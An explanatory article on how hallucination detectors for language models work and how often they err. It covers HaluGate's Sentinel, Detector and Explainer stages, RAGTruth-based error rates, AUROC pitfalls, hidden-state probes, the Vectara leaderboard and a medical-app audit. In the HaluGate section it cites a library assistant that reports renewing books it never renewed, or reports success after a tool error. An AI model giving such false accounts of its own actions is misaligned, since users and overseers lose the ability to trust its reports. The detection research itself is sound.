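All of these are still counts of flags. AWS's record has no field for a human reviewer's verdict, so customers who want to count confirmed fabrications have to keep reviewers' labels separately and match them to the stored answers.

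## HaluGate: checking answers word by word as they are served

HaluGate is an open-source checker that a company can run on its own machines instead of sending its answers to a cloud provider's service. It is part of vLLM Semantic Router, a program that sits between users and a company's language models and chooses which model handles each request. Both questions and answers pass through the router, so it can check an answer before the user sees it. The open-source project vLLM, which develops the router, announced HaluGate in December 2025 (vLLM, 2025), and *vLLM Semantic Router* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes its design in more detail.

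HaluGate labels individual tokens, so it can pick out one wrong number in an otherwise sound sentence. It uses three small models in sequence. The Sentinel decides whether a question needs checking, the Detector marks suspect words in the answer, and the Explainer compares each marked passage with the source.

### The Eiffel Tower question

vLLM's announcement, *Token-Level Truth*, follows one exchange through all three stages. A user asks, "When was the Eiffel Tower built?" The language model calls a landmark-lookup tool, which returns the dates 1887–1889, a height of 330 metres and the location, Paris. The model then answers that the tower was built in 1950 and is 500 metres tall.

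The Sentinel reads only the user's question. Its developers trained it on 50,000 prompts, half of them factual questions and half requests for things like poems, code and opinions. It classifies the Eiffel Tower question as one that needs checking, and the router stores that classification and the tool result until the answer arrives.

The Detector receives the tool result, the question and the answer as one text. It is an encoder, a model that reads a whole text at once and labels it instead of writing more. It labels each token of the answer as supported or hallucinated, and the software joins neighbouring hallucinated tokens into spans, here "1950" and "500 meters". The design follows LettuceDetect, which Ádám Kovács and Gábor Recski released in 2025. They trained it on RAGTruth, a collection of answers in which people had marked the unsupported words.

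The Explainer is an entailment model that takes the tool result and one span at a time, and returns one of three verdicts. "Contradiction" gets a severity of 4, "neutral" gets 2, and "entailment" gets 0. If the verdict is "entailment", HaluGate drops the flag as a false alarm. Both Eiffel Tower spans contradict the tool result.

| Stage | Input | Output in the example | Threshold | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
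| Sentinel | Question | Needs checking (confidence 0.87) | 0.6 | 12 ms |
| Detector | Tool result, question, answer | "1950", "500 meters" (confidence 0.92) | 0.8 | 45 ms |
| Explainer | Tool result, one span | Contradiction, for each span | 0.9 | 18 ms |

In vLLM's example of the last stage, the Detector marks only "1950", but the Explainer compares "built in 1950" with the tower's real dates. A number alone isn't a claim that an entailment model can judge, so the software has to add some of the surrounding words first. vLLM doesn't explain how the software does this.

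The severity scores don't measure how likely a statement is to be fabricated. If the library's assistant used HaluGate with the opening notice as its source, the wrong borrowing limit would get a 4. The invented Mill Road branch would probably get a 2, because the notice doesn't mention branches. The true sentence about the railway station would probably get a 2 as well.

### Tool results as the grounding source

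When a model calls a tool, the result is usually the information it needs to answer the question. HaluGate treats this result like a retrieved document, and the router doesn't have to search for evidence because the result is already in the conversation. Liu and colleagues expect database results and calculations to make detection much more precise, but they don't report a test of this. Like any check against a source, HaluGate misses errors that are in the source itself.

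If the Sentinel classifies a question as factual but there is no tool result or other source, the Detector has nothing to compare the answer with. HaluGate then labels the answer "unverified". In one of vLLM's examples, a model gives Einstein's birth year as 1900 without calling a tool. A correct birth year would get the same label, so an operator shouldn't count these answers as hallucinations.

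HaluGate could also miss the library assistant's false report of a renewal. The assistant never called the renewal tool, so there is no result to contradict the report. The Sentinel may not even send the exchange for checking, because "Please renew my books" isn't a factual question. HaluGate is more likely to catch a false report when the assistant calls the tool, gets an error message and reports success anyway, provided the Sentinel sends the exchange for checking.

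### Headers, warnings and blocks

An operator can choose among four actions for a flagged answer:

- **none** records the result and changes nothing
- **header** adds the result to the response's HTTP headers, which software can read but users don't normally see
- **body** puts a warning in the text
- **block** returns an error in place of the answer

HaluGate is off by default, according to *Hallucination Detection*, part of vLLM Semantic Router's documentation. Operators turn it on for particular kinds of request, and the main sample configuration uses the header action. For the Eiffel Tower answer, the headers list the two spans, count two contradictions and give a maximum severity of 4. The company's own software has to act on these headers, or the user will still see the false claim that the tower dates from 1950.

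The documentation recommends blocking for high-stakes applications, and its sample for an agent that queries a database uses that action. HaluGate blocks answers based on flagged spans, unlike Amazon's block, which is based on a score. The documentation lists no setting for blocking only contradictions, but an operator can do this by choosing the header action and having other software block answers with a severity of 4. For an unverified answer, the available actions are header, body and none.

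### The evidence for the division of labour

vLLM describes the last two stages as a division of labour. The Detector supplies recall by catching possible problems, and the Explainer supplies precision by removing false alarms. It is a sensible plan, but the published measurements don't show that it works.

On its own, the Detector has an F1 score of 59% for hallucinated tokens. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R), so it is high only when both are high. vLLM also reports that the Detector misses nearly half of hallucinations and that a third of its flags are wrong, which implies a recall of about 53% and a precision of about 67%. This recall is low, given that the Detector is the stage meant to provide high recall.

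The Explainer can't recover anything the Detector missed, because it receives only the marked spans. Even a perfect Explainer, which removed every false flag and kept every correct one, would raise precision to 100% but leave recall at 53%, for an F1 of about 69%. A real one will also drop some correct flags, lowering recall further. vLLM gives no precision or recall for the two stages together, and Liu and colleagues list HaluGate's accuracy on standard benchmarks among evaluations still "under preparation".

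vLLM does have a reason for using two models. Its developers tried training one model to find the bad tokens and classify the type of error, and its F1 was only 21.7%. That supports separating the tasks, but it doesn't show how many false alarms the Explainer removes. Some operators won't get that benefit anyway, since the Explainer is optional and the documentation's sample for a customer-support bot turns it off.

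The developers may also have tuned this kind of detector too cautiously for use in HaluGate. *Fast and Faithful* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that reads up to 32,000 tokens. The team rejected training methods that raised recall because they also caused too many false alarms. That makes sense for a detector working alone, but if a later stage does remove false alarms, the detector should flag more freely. An operator who trusts the Explainer could try lowering the Detector's threshold of 0.8.

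*Fast and Faithful* also tested detection in documents averaging about 17,500 tokens, after a language model had inserted errors into half of the answers. The long-context detector found 55% of the hallucinated content. A detector limited to 8,000 tokens, which truncated the input in 95% of cases, found 6%. The paper attributes this to evidence lying outside the part the shorter model could read. That explains missed contradictions better than missed inventions, since a claim with no support anywhere in a document should look just as unsupported when only half of the document is read. Even with the full text, the long-context detector's F1 of 0.50 and recall of 0.55 imply a precision of about 46%, so more than half of what it marked was not hallucinated.

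A newer detector from LettuceDetect's developers does better on tool results. Kovács, He and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Document Grounding*, tested it on 617 answers about the output of programming tools, such as test reports and search results. Of the text it marked, 74% was wrong, and it marked 70% of all the wrong text, both measured in characters. A language model had inserted the errors, so mistakes in real use may be harder or easier to find. The developers, who post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face as KRLabsOrg, announced that vLLM Semantic Router now supports the new models. The test covered only the detector, not HaluGate's whole sequence.

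### Speed and skipped questions

vLLM reports a median delay of 76 milliseconds for all three stages, compared with two to five seconds for asking GPT-4 to judge the answer. Its slow-case figure of 162 milliseconds is the sum of the 99th-percentile times of the separate steps. That is probably pessimistic, because the steps are unlikely all to be slow on the same request.

Both totals apply to short tool results. Detection takes about 125 milliseconds with a 4,000-token source and 365 milliseconds with a 16,000-token one. Times also depend on the hardware and software. Liu and colleagues measured a median of 55 milliseconds for the fact-check classifier on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, whereas vLLM reported 12 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. The router runs this classifier alongside others, so it may add little delay.

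The Sentinel saves work by skipping questions that don't need a check. Liu and colleagues give the expected cost per question as

expected cost = S + p × (D + k × E)

Here S, D and E are the times taken by the Sentinel, the Detector and one Explainer verdict, p is the share of questions that need checking, and k is the average number of marked spans per checked answer. With vLLM's median times, p = 0.5 and k = 1, the average time per question is 12 + 0.5 × (45 + 18) = 43.5 milliseconds. Checking every answer without the Sentinel would take 63 milliseconds, so the Sentinel saves 31%. For a 16,000-token source, the same calculation gives a 47% saving.

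The share of real questions that can skip checking is uncertain. Liu and colleagues put it at 40–60% "in practice", but don't describe the traffic behind that range. vLLM's announcement uses a share of about 35% and claims an efficiency gain of 72.2%. Skipping 35% of questions would save 72% of the checking time only if those questions would have taken much longer to check than the rest.

Neither share measures how many questions the Sentinel was right to skip. llm-semantic-router's *HaluGate Sentinel*, the model's description on Hugging Face, reports 96.4% accuracy on validation data. If half of the validation questions were factual, as in the training data, the Sentinel missed at most 7.2% of the factual ones, the rate if every error was a missed factual question. It also correctly classified all 27 prompts in a set of borderline cases, but a model with a true error rate of 10% would do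 so about one time in seventeen.

The developers trained the Sentinel only on English and warn that it may misclassify ambiguous questions such as "Is time travel possible?" For medicine, law and finance, they advise settings that send more questions for checking. The default threshold of 0.6 instead sends fewer, since even a question with an estimated 55% chance of needing a check goes unchecked.

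### How misses multiply

Suppose a member asks the library's assistant for a cheerful poem about its opening hours. If the Sentinel treats this as creative writing, nothing checks the poem, even if it invents a Sunday opening. HaluGate catches a fabrication only if the Sentinel sends the question on, the Detector marks the fabrication and the Explainer keeps the flag. The recall of the whole sequence is therefore a product:

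overall recall = Sentinel recall × Detector recall × share of correct flags that the Explainer keeps

As an example with invented figures, if the Sentinel passes on 95% of fabrications and the Detector flags 80% of those, the two stages together catch 76%. If the Explainer then keeps 90% of the correct flags, all three catch about 68%. Multiplying the rates this way is valid only if each rate is measured on the cases that the earlier stages passed on. If the Detector's 80% is instead measured on all fabrications, including those the Sentinel skips, the first two stages together could catch anywhere from 75% to 80%.

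The design's appeal is that combining the stages also reduces false alarms. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, 50 of them fabricated, the detector raised 40 correct flags and 95 false ones. Suppose all 1,000 answer factual questions, the Sentinel sends on 95% of both sound and fabricated answers, and the Explainer keeps 90% of correct flags and 40% of false ones. About 34 correct flags and 36 false ones remain. Precision rises from 30% to 49%, but 16 fabrications reach readers unflagged instead of 10. A company that only logs flags might welcome this trade-off, but a hospital probably shouldn't.

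Based on the published figures, the Detector probably misses more fabrications than the Sentinel does. The Sentinel's misses are harder to discover, though, because a skipped answer has no Detector result to review.

The Sentinel skips programming questions by design, so overall recall on them is close to zero. Code has its own fabrications, such as calls to functions that don't exist. *Beyond Document Grounding* gives the example of `torch.cuda.set_active_device`, a plausible name that the researchers' software put in place of a real one. But sending code to the older kind of detector would produce many false alarms. When Kovács and colleagues ran the original LettuceDetect on coding answers, only 11% of the text it marked was wrong, and it found 37% of the wrong text. Their new detector reached about 60% on both measures.

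### Counting HaluGate's flags

vLLM also proposes HaluGate as a way to compare language models. An evaluator would run each model on a set of questions with sources, pass the answers through the Detector and the Explainer, and report the share flagged. This is a flag rate, so the evaluator would have to correct it for HaluGate's error rates on each model's answers.

For live traffic, the router stores HaluGate's results for each request, but as of July 2026 it had no production component to combine them into a record for each model. vLLM Semantic Router's *feat* (2026), a feature request from that month, proposes one with a minimum sample size and an uncertainty estimate. It also notes that the stored records don't always identify the exact version of the model or of the router's settings. A count over several months could therefore mix answers from two versions of a model, or flags from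 two thresholds.

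## How often detectors are wrong: RAGTruth and later tests

Amazon, Microsoft and Google publish almost no error rates for their grounding checks, so outsiders learn about detector errors mainly from public test sets. Many published results come from one test set, RAGTruth. It also supplied the training data for LettuceDetect, the model for HaluGate's detector. *CORTEX* (2026), which presents another detector, calls RAGTruth the only public benchmark of document-based answers with human labels detailed enough to test detectors word by word.

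### How people labelled the answers

For *RAGTruth* (2024), Niu, Wu and colleagues gave 2,965 tasks to six language models and kept one answer per task from each model, 17,790 in all. The models answered 989 everyday questions using three retrieved passages for each, wrote overviews of 1,033 restaurants and nightlife venues from Yelp data, and summarised 943 news articles. The models made the errors in the course of these tasks, whereas in several other test sets, including the one for LettuceDetect's newer models, a language model inserted the errors on purpose.

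Annotators marked every stretch of text that conflicted with the source or had no basis in it. In one example, the source recommends 3D ultrasounds between weeks 20 and 32 of pregnancy and says the best pictures come between weeks 24 and 30. A model advised going "between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures", and the annotators marked that phrase as a conflict. They also recorded whether each error was evident or subtle. Unsupported text was much more common than conflicting text, especially in answers to questions.

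Two people labelled each answer independently, and a third reviewed it if their markings differed considerably. The first two agreed on 91.8% of whole answers and 78.8% of marked spans. If each had marked 43% of answers at random (the share that turned out to contain an error), they would have agreed about half the time, so 91.8% is good. These careful readers still disagreed on about one answer in twelve, and if a detector's measured error rate were much lower than that, the labels themselves would be in doubt.

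Niu and colleagues follow the strict faithfulness rule, under which a true statement counts as a hallucination if the source doesn't support it. Their examples include a local officer's name that isn't in the article and a claim that a restaurant takes credit cards. They chose this rule because models often get such details wrong and companies usually tell models not to add any. An extra label marks additions that may be true, so other researchers can leave them out. Another label marks claims based on empty fields in the Yelp data, which some models treat as "no". If the field for Wi-Fi is blank and the model writes that the bar has none, the annotators count an error.

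Most later tests reduce these markings to one verdict per answer, counting an answer as hallucinated if it contains any marked span. By that rule, 43.1% of the answers are hallucinated, ranging from 29.1% for questions to 68.6% for the Yelp overviews. An overview with one unsupported remark about parking counts the same as one that is mostly invented. RAGTruth's rates therefore measure how often answers contain anything ungrounded, and the rate of fabrication must be lower.

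### Wrong verdicts per 1,000 answers

RAGTruth reserves 2,700 answers for testing, 34.9% of them ungrounded, and leaves 15,090 for training detectors. In *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (July 2026), Răduță, Velicu and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best F1 (the combined measure of precision and recall) on the training answers, then applied it unchanged to the test answers, much as a company would set a threshold on past traffic and apply it to future traffic.

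The researchers work for FlowX.AI, which offers a checking system called HALO. HALO isn't public, so they wrote a small open version of one part of it. This version searches the source for each checkable value in the answer, accepts exact and near matches, and tests whether figures add up. Its precision was 41.5% and its recall was 84.2%.

Suppose a company blocks every answer this check flags. Of 1,000 answers like those in the test, 349 are ungrounded. The check flags 84.2% of them, which is 294, and misses 55. Those 294 make up 41.5% of all blocked answers, so the company blocks 294 / 0.415 = 708 in total, and 414 of these are grounded. Users receive the other 292 answers, of which 55, or 19%, are ungrounded.

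The same conversion works for the detectors that Niu and colleagues tested in their original paper:

| Detector | Ungrounded answers blocked | Ungrounded answers missed | Sound answers blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo with a detection prompt | 342 | 7 | 387 |
| SelfCheckGPT, which compares repeated samples | 251 | 98 | 254 |
| Llama-2-13B, trained on RAGTruth | 282 | 67 | 85 |
| Matching rules, July 2026 | 294 | 55 | 414 |

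GPT-4-turbo missed almost no ungrounded answers, but it blocked more sound answers than ungrounded ones. The much smaller Llama model, trained on labels from the same annotators, made far fewer mistakes in total. The GPT-4-turbo results may be hard to reproduce. Vectara, which makes its own detector, reran GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo with the same prompt template and reports results that differ significantly from the published ones.

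Finding the exact fabricated words is harder. Niu and colleagues compared the text each detector marked with the text annotators marked, character by character. On this measure, GPT-4-turbo's precision fell to 18.4%, while the trained Llama model had 55.6% precision and 50.2% recall. A company that highlights suspect phrases will probably get worse results than those in the table.

A detector can also estimate the overall rate well while getting many individual answers wrong. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used a newly trained Llama-2-13B detector that flagged 916 of the 2,700 test answers, or 33.9%, close to the true rate of 34.9%. The earlier Llama detector's 85 false alarms and 67 misses in the table also nearly cancel in the total, but each of those 152 mistakes would affect a user.

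F1 can make a detector look better than it is. Răduță and colleagues report that their matching rules reach an F1 of 0.776 on the Yelp overviews, and they call the rules a strong detector for that kind of structured data. But 64.3% of the overviews in the test are ungrounded, judging by the range of task rates in *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026). A program that flagged every overview would have 64.3% precision and 100% recall, for an F1 of 0.783. The matching rules' precision and recall imply that they wrongly flagged about 91% of the grounded overviews. On questions, about four in five of their flags were wrong. Răduță and colleagues do say that the method is not a general-purpose detector.

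The base rate also changed between the training answers and the test, which affects how well the threshold works. Niu and colleagues count 7,664 ungrounded answers in the whole collection, which means about 45% of the training answers were ungrounded, ten points more than in the test. When errors are that common, the threshold with the best F1 tends to flag a large share of answers. The change in base rate would be greater in most real deployments. If only 5% of a company's answers were ungrounded and the matching rules kept the same recall and false-positive rate, then for every 1,000 answers they would block 42 ungrounded ones, miss 8, and block 604 sound ones.

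### What an AUROC leaves out

Răduță and colleagues also used two newer models to judge the test answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached an AUROC of 0.846 and GPT-5.4-mini 0.843, well above the matching rules' 0.640. Averaging each judge's score with the rules' score lowered the AUROC slightly, to 0.841 and 0.837. The researchers designed HALO to combine independent signals, and they concede that a plain average is the wrong way to do it.

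In these results, the judges rank answers much better than the rules do, but someone setting up a block also needs to know how many sound answers it will stop. AUROC does not measure this, because it averages over all possible thresholds, including ones nobody would use. Two detectors with the same AUROC can perform very differently at the threshold a company needs.

Suppose detector A scores half of the fabricated answers higher than any sound answer and scatters the other half evenly among the sound ones. Detector B scores half of the sound answers lower than any fabricated answer and mixes the other half evenly with the fabricated ones. Both have an AUROC of 0.75. If a company wants to catch 25 of the 50 fabrications in 1,000 answers, it can do so with no false alarms using A, but must block about 238 sound answers using B. A is therefore better for automatic blocking, while B is better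 for reducing the number of answers people have to review, because it can rule out half of the sound answers without missing a fabrication.

Small test sets make this worse. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) tests Jev, a detector that outputs a probability, on a conversational version of RAGTruth with only 12 positive cases. The AUROC was 0.976, close to perfect, but the F1 at a threshold of 0.5 was 0.522. A detector would get that F1 if it caught all 12 cases and raised 22 false alarms, or if it caught 6 and raised 5.

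AUROC is still useful to researchers because it doesn't depend on how common errors are. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) could therefore sample 300 hallucinated and 300 clean RAGTruth answers without distorting its main measure. Precision from such a balanced sample would mislead a buyer. The detector in the earlier example, which had 30% precision on 1,000 answers, would have 89% precision on a balanced sample.

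### Pooled results for the Grounding Probe

Rathmayr and colleagues reported one of the best AUROCs on RAGTruth in October 2026. Their detector reads the internal state of a language model they call the observer. The observer generates no text, and only processes the source, the question and a finished answer that it did not write.

As the observer reads, it computes a long list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. The detector takes these lists from a layer near the middle of the network, averages them over the answer's tokens and compresses the average to 512 numbers. A simple classifier then turns the 512 numbers, x, into a probability:

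P(ungrounded) = σ(w · x + b)

Here w and b are weights learned from the 15,090 training answers, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Most earlier detectors of this type use the hidden states of the model that wrote the answer. A company that rents a closed model can't access its hidden states, but it can run an open observer model on the text.

The probe's AUROC was 0.894 with a 14-billion-parameter observer. LettuceDetect, which marks tokens, had an AUROC of 0.864 on the same answers. A weighted average of the two detectors' scores (45% LettuceDetect, 55% probe) had an AUROC of 0.924.

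The AUROC of 0.924 comes from pooling all 2,700 test answers. Rathmayr and colleagues also computed it separately for each of the three tasks, which gave an average of 0.901, and for each of the six models that wrote the answers, which gave an average of 0.896. They warn that pooling makes detection easier.

A detector can raise its pooled AUROC just by recognising Yelp overviews, because 64.3% of them are ungrounded, against 17.8% of answers in the task with the lowest rate. In the random pairs used to calculate the pooled score, the ungrounded answer is therefore often an overview and the sound one often isn't. Based on the benchmark's published rates, a program that ranked answers only by how often their task produces ungrounded ones would have a pooled AUROC of about 0.73, but would score 0.5, which is chance, within any one task. The July matching rules did worse than this program would,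 with a pooled AUROC of 0.640.

The blended detector still scores 0.901 within tasks, so it clearly does far more than recognise the task. A company normally runs one model on one kind of work, so the narrower figures are more relevant to it. For GPT-4's answers, the blend's AUROC was 0.872, with a 95% interval from 0.807 to 0.930. The interval is wide because only 42 of GPT-4's 450 test answers are ungrounded.

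The fixed threshold also performs much worse on the two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo, whose error rates are near 10%. At a threshold of 0.5, the blend's F1 is 0.820 on the pooled test and between 0.563 and 0.579 on those two models. The F1 of the probe alone drops from 0.763 to about 0.40. The lower base rate alone could explain much of the blend's drop. A detector with 80% recall and a 10% false-positive rate has an F1 of 0.81 when 35% of answers are ungrounded and 0.59 when 10% are, even though it distinguishes grounded from ungrounded answers equally well in both cases. Whatever the cause, more of the blend's flags are wrong on these two models, and Rathmayr and colleagues advise anyone with a different base rate to set their own threshold.

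They also disclose that they chose the blend's weights on the test answers, after scoring about 944 configurations on the same answers. Picking the best of many scores on one test set inflates the reported score, but apparently not by much here. When they chose a configuration on a random half of the test answers and scored it on the other half, the AUROC was only 0.002 lower.

Probes of the observers' internal states detected unsupported answers far better than the observers' own replies did. When the researchers asked the same four observers directly whether any part of the answer lacked support, the replies had AUROCs of 0.418 to 0.728, compared with 0.879 to 0.894 for the probes. The researchers used one untuned prompt, and the score below 0.5 suggests that it suited at least one model badly. Prompting can work much better, since the two commercial judges in the July test scored about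 0.845 on the same 2,700 answers.

### Detection without a source

Many chatbot answers have no supplied document to check against. For these, a detector can measure the model's uncertainty, on the theory that it is higher when the model is fabricating.

The cheapest signal is the probability the model gave to its own words. Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HalluGuard*, review methods of this kind, many of which build on the average

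U = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token t | earlier tokens)

over the T tokens of an answer. A high U means that the model found its own wording improbable. Among the methods that sample several answers, semantic entropy groups the samples by meaning, so that "Paris" and "the French capital" count as agreement. By an estimate that Rathmayr and colleagues cite, it costs five to ten times as much as writing one answer. A cheaper option reads the writing model's hidden states, which requires access to its weights. *LUMINA* (2025) takes that approach for document-based answers. It reports an AUROC of 0.857 on the GPT-4 and ChatGPT answers in RAGTruth, about the same as the observer blend's 0.865 on those two models.

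Sampling fails when a model repeats the same mistake. In *The Detectability Gap* (September 2026), Darshan, Pranav A and colleagues measured how often that happens. They gave four small open models short factual questions from three public datasets (TriviaQA, HotpotQA and PopQA), asking each model every question three times. They counted a question as hallucinated if none of the three answers contained the reference answer, so "hallucination" here means a wrong answer and can include a refusal. In one example, Llama 3.1 responded three times that it could not determine a cathedral's religion.

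The researchers call a repeated wrong answer a "ghost" and a changing one "flickering". Asked for Charles Dickens's last, unfinished novel, which was *The Mystery of Edwin Drood*, the model LLaDA answered *Bleak House* all three times. Ghosts made up 59% to 77% of the questions on which three of the four models hallucinated, and 16% to 30% for the fourth, Dream. All of these shares fell when the researchers used a stricter test of whether two answers meant the same thing.

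Disagreement among the samples separated flickering errors from correct answers with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.96. For ghosts, the range was 0.34 to 0.55, around chance. Darshan and colleagues point out that part of this gap is circular, because they used agreement both to define ghosts and to look for them. They then kept the same groups but measured differences in the wording and meaning of the full responses instead. Ghosts were still harder to find than flickering errors for every model on every dataset, though the gap in AUROC shrank to between 0.08 and 0.29.

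They also built a detector that combines 36 signals, including agreement across the samples and features of the question. With a threshold that wrongly flagged at most 30% of correctly answered questions, it caught 66% of the hallucinated questions from TriviaQA, 69% from HotpotQA and 88% from PopQA. It was still worse at catching ghosts than flickering errors. On TriviaQA, it caught 58% of ghosts and 92% of flickering errors.

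These three figures are for LLaDA 8B, a masked diffusion language model, which starts with blanks and fills them in over many steps (128 in this case). The detector uses the order in which the model fills the blanks and its confidence as it does so. Most chatbots instead write one token after another, so the detector wouldn't work on them without changes. LLaDA's confidence alone was no help on TriviaQA, where it averaged 0.951 for correct answers and 0.950 for wrong ones.

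A false-positive limit of 30% is also very high. LLaDA got half of the TriviaQA questions wrong, so out of 1,000 questions the detector would catch 330 errors, miss 170 and wrongly flag up to 150 correct answers. If a better model got only 5% wrong and the detector's rates stayed the same, it would catch 33 errors and wrongly flag up to 285 correct answers. Darshan and colleagues present the detector as a candidate safeguard and say users would have to check whether the limit suits their own needs.

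### When the detector produces the published rate

Some companies use a detector to publish hallucination rates for language models. The best-known example is probably the leaderboard that Vectara started in 2023, which covered more than 130 models by 2025. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. Vectara asks each model to summarise the same articles and stick to the text. It then runs its own detector, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), on every summary. The share of summaries flagged is published as the model's hallucination rate, with no correction for the detector's mistakes.

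Most of the researchers had worked at Vectara, and they openly report HHEM's limits. They tested an open version, HHEM-2.1-Open, and measured its balanced accuracy, which is the average of its success rates on ungrounded and on sound summaries. Random guessing scores 50%. HHEM scored 64.4% on RAGTruth's summaries when it judged each one whole, even though its training data included the benchmark's training split. It scored 67.7% when another model first split the summaries into claims.

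The correction formula for flag rates divides by recall minus the false-positive rate, which equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one. At a balanced accuracy of 64.4%, that is about 0.29. If one model's summaries are ungrounded one percentage point more often than another's, the published rates therefore differ by only about 0.3 points. A one-point difference in how often HHEM wrongly flags the two models' sound summaries changes that gap by almost a full point, so a small gap on the leaderboard could reflect writing style as easily as accuracy.

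Bao and colleagues released a harder test, FaithBench, in October 2024. It contains human-labelled summaries by ten language models of 75 articles from Vectara's leaderboard. The annotators classed hallucinations as unwanted, benign (supported by general knowledge but not by the article) or questionable. Of the 750 labelled summaries that Tamber and colleagues analyse, 53% have an unwanted hallucination as their main label, and including the benign and questionable cases raises the share to 73%. The ranking of the ten models also depends on which labels are counted.

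HHEM's balanced accuracy on FaithBench was 52.6% for whole summaries, where random guessing would score 50%. This understates its normal performance, because Bao and colleagues had picked articles on which detectors, including HHEM, disagreed. But o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model that was not used in the selection, reached only 68.8%.

Tamber and colleagues therefore proposed a different judge, FaithJudge, which is given other summaries of the same article along with their human annotations. With o3-mini as the judge, it reached 84.0% on FaithBench. It caught 322 of 396 summaries with unwanted hallucinations and wrongly flagged 27 of 203 clean ones. Its ranking of the ten models was also closer to the human ranking, with 6 of 45 pairs reversed, compared with 16 for the existing leaderboard. However, it works only for articles that people have already annotated. The new leaderboard also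 counts invalid responses, such as a failure to summarise, as hallucinations, so its rate, too, includes more than ungrounded text.

In November 2025 Vectara changed the test behind its main leaderboard. According to Vectara, the test set grew from 1,000 articles to more than 7,700, and a more detailed prompt gives models a fixed sentence to use when declining. The old articles had a median length of about 217 words. DEV.co's *Hallucination Leaderboard* says the new ones range from 50 to 24,000 words, and lists a newer detector, HHEM-2.3. AI CERTs reported that the best model's hallucination rate at launch was 3.3%.

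A model's old and new rates can't be compared to tell whether it got better or worse, because the articles, the prompt and the detector all changed. Vectara could separate the causes by running the new detector on the old summaries. The 3.3% is also hard to interpret by itself. If HHEM-2.3 raised no false alarms but caught only half of the ungrounded summaries, the true rate would be 6.6%. If most of its flags were false, the true rate would be close to zero. Outsiders can't check because Vectara keeps the new articles private, which also prevents developers from training their models on the test. According to DEV.co, Vectara last updated the leaderboard in May 2026.

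LLM-AggreFact, which gathers claims and source documents from earlier labelled collections, also tests detectors outside RAGTruth. *Just Ask Jev* reports an AUROC of 0.755 for the detector on the harder of its two LLM-AggreFact sets, compared with 0.880 on RAGTruth with a question tailored to the task.

### How far RAGTruth's results carry

All six models that wrote RAGTruth's answers date from 2023, and newer models probably make fewer and subtler mistakes. Niu and colleagues found that detectors already missed more of the subtle ones. Rathmayr and colleagues partly tested whether a probe works on unfamiliar models by retraining it without one model's answers and then testing it on those answers. This lowered its AUROC by at most about 0.02, which is good evidence that the probe doesn't need training on answers from the model it checks, but the excluded model was always from 2023 too. *LUMINA*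 uses an extended test set with labelled answers from Llama-3-8B, which helps a little, though that model is also small and old.

The second worry is that a detector trained and tested on the same annotators' work may learn their habits. Rathmayr and colleagues ran their probes unchanged on HaluEval, a different benchmark. The AUROCs were 0.837 to 0.943 for question answering, 0.682 to 0.804 for dialogue and 0.643 to 0.704 for summaries. They cite the question-answering result in response to the worry, but concede that the other two leave it open. The summary result is more troubling than the dialogue result because RAGTruth contains thousands of summaries for a probe to learn from.

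The labels also contain some mistakes. *Just Ask Jev* describes one RAGTruth answer that is labelled negative even though it adds "which killed 224 people", a figure that isn't in the source. A detector that correctly flags this answer is scored as giving a false positive. A few such mistakes hardly matter when a third of answers are ungrounded, but they could distort a measured false-positive rate of 1% or 2%.

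RAGTruth has been public since early 2024, so later models may have been trained on it. Rathmayr and colleagues acknowledge this for all four of their observers, and it also applies to the commercial judges in the July test. Such training probably isn't the main reason for the probe's success, because observers that had memorised which answers were bad should have done better when asked directly.

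The benchmark's texts are in English, and its sources are short. The longest test input fills about two thirds of the observer's 4,096-token limit, while the long-document test of HaluGate's detector used sources averaging 17,500 tokens. Rathmayr and colleagues make no claims about other languages or about medicine, law or finance.

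## A medical assistant in Zanzibar: removing the detector's false alarms

A detector that raises many false alarms can still help count fabricated statements if a second check removes the false alarms. HaluGate's Explainer is meant to do this for marked words while the user waits. *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) did it for whole answers in an audit of a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar.

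MAM-AI is an Android app that works offline. When a nurse types a question, the app finds three relevant passages in a collection of 87 clinical documents, and Google's Gemma 4 E4B, a small language model on the device, writes an answer that cites them. The app is still a research prototype. A funding delay prevented a planned study with nurse-midwives, so the audit used test questions and the audit's flags never blocked an answer. Ren used the results to help decide which model the app should run.

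Ren gave the same 2,989 questions to Gemma 4, to Gemma 3n (another Google model small enough for the device) and to Qwen3.5-397B, a far larger model that needs a server. Each model answered under three prompts: the original, a revision called G1, and G2, which adds a consultation structure to G1. The app uses G1, which tells the model to give concrete first steps before it suggests a referral. The nine combinations of model and prompt, called arms, produced 26,901 answers.

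In every arm, the models received the same passages, which Qwen3.5-397B had already graded as complete and specific, so any wrong answers came from the writing model rather than the search. The app does not have pre-graded passages. In a separate test, its search found no complete and specific passage for about 30% of queries, so ungrounded answers may be more common in use than in the audit.

### Two passes over each answer

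The first pass used Lynx-70B, a detector from the company Patronus AI. Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues built it by training Meta's Llama 3 on 2,400 examples (*Lynx*, 2024). The detector reads a question, a source and an answer, writes out its reasoning and ends with PASS or FAIL. In the second pass, OpenAI's GPT-5 read every answer that Lynx had marked FAIL and sorted it into one of five categories: contradiction, unsupported addition, omission, refusal or unclear. Only contradictions and unsupported additions count towards the published rate.

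One passage in the app's collection concerns magnesium sulfate, a drug that prevents seizures in women with dangerously high blood pressure in pregnancy. It tells staff to withhold the drug if the woman takes fewer than 16 breaths a minute, has no knee reflex, or has passed less than 30 mL of urine an hour over the past four hours. If a nurse asked when to withhold it, the categories would work like this:

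| Invented answer | Category | Counts? |
|---|---|---|
| "Withhold it if she takes fewer than 10 breaths a minute." | Contradiction | Yes |
| All three conditions, plus "Give calcium gluconate if she stops breathing." | Unsupported addition | Yes |
| The breathing and reflex conditions only | Omission | No |
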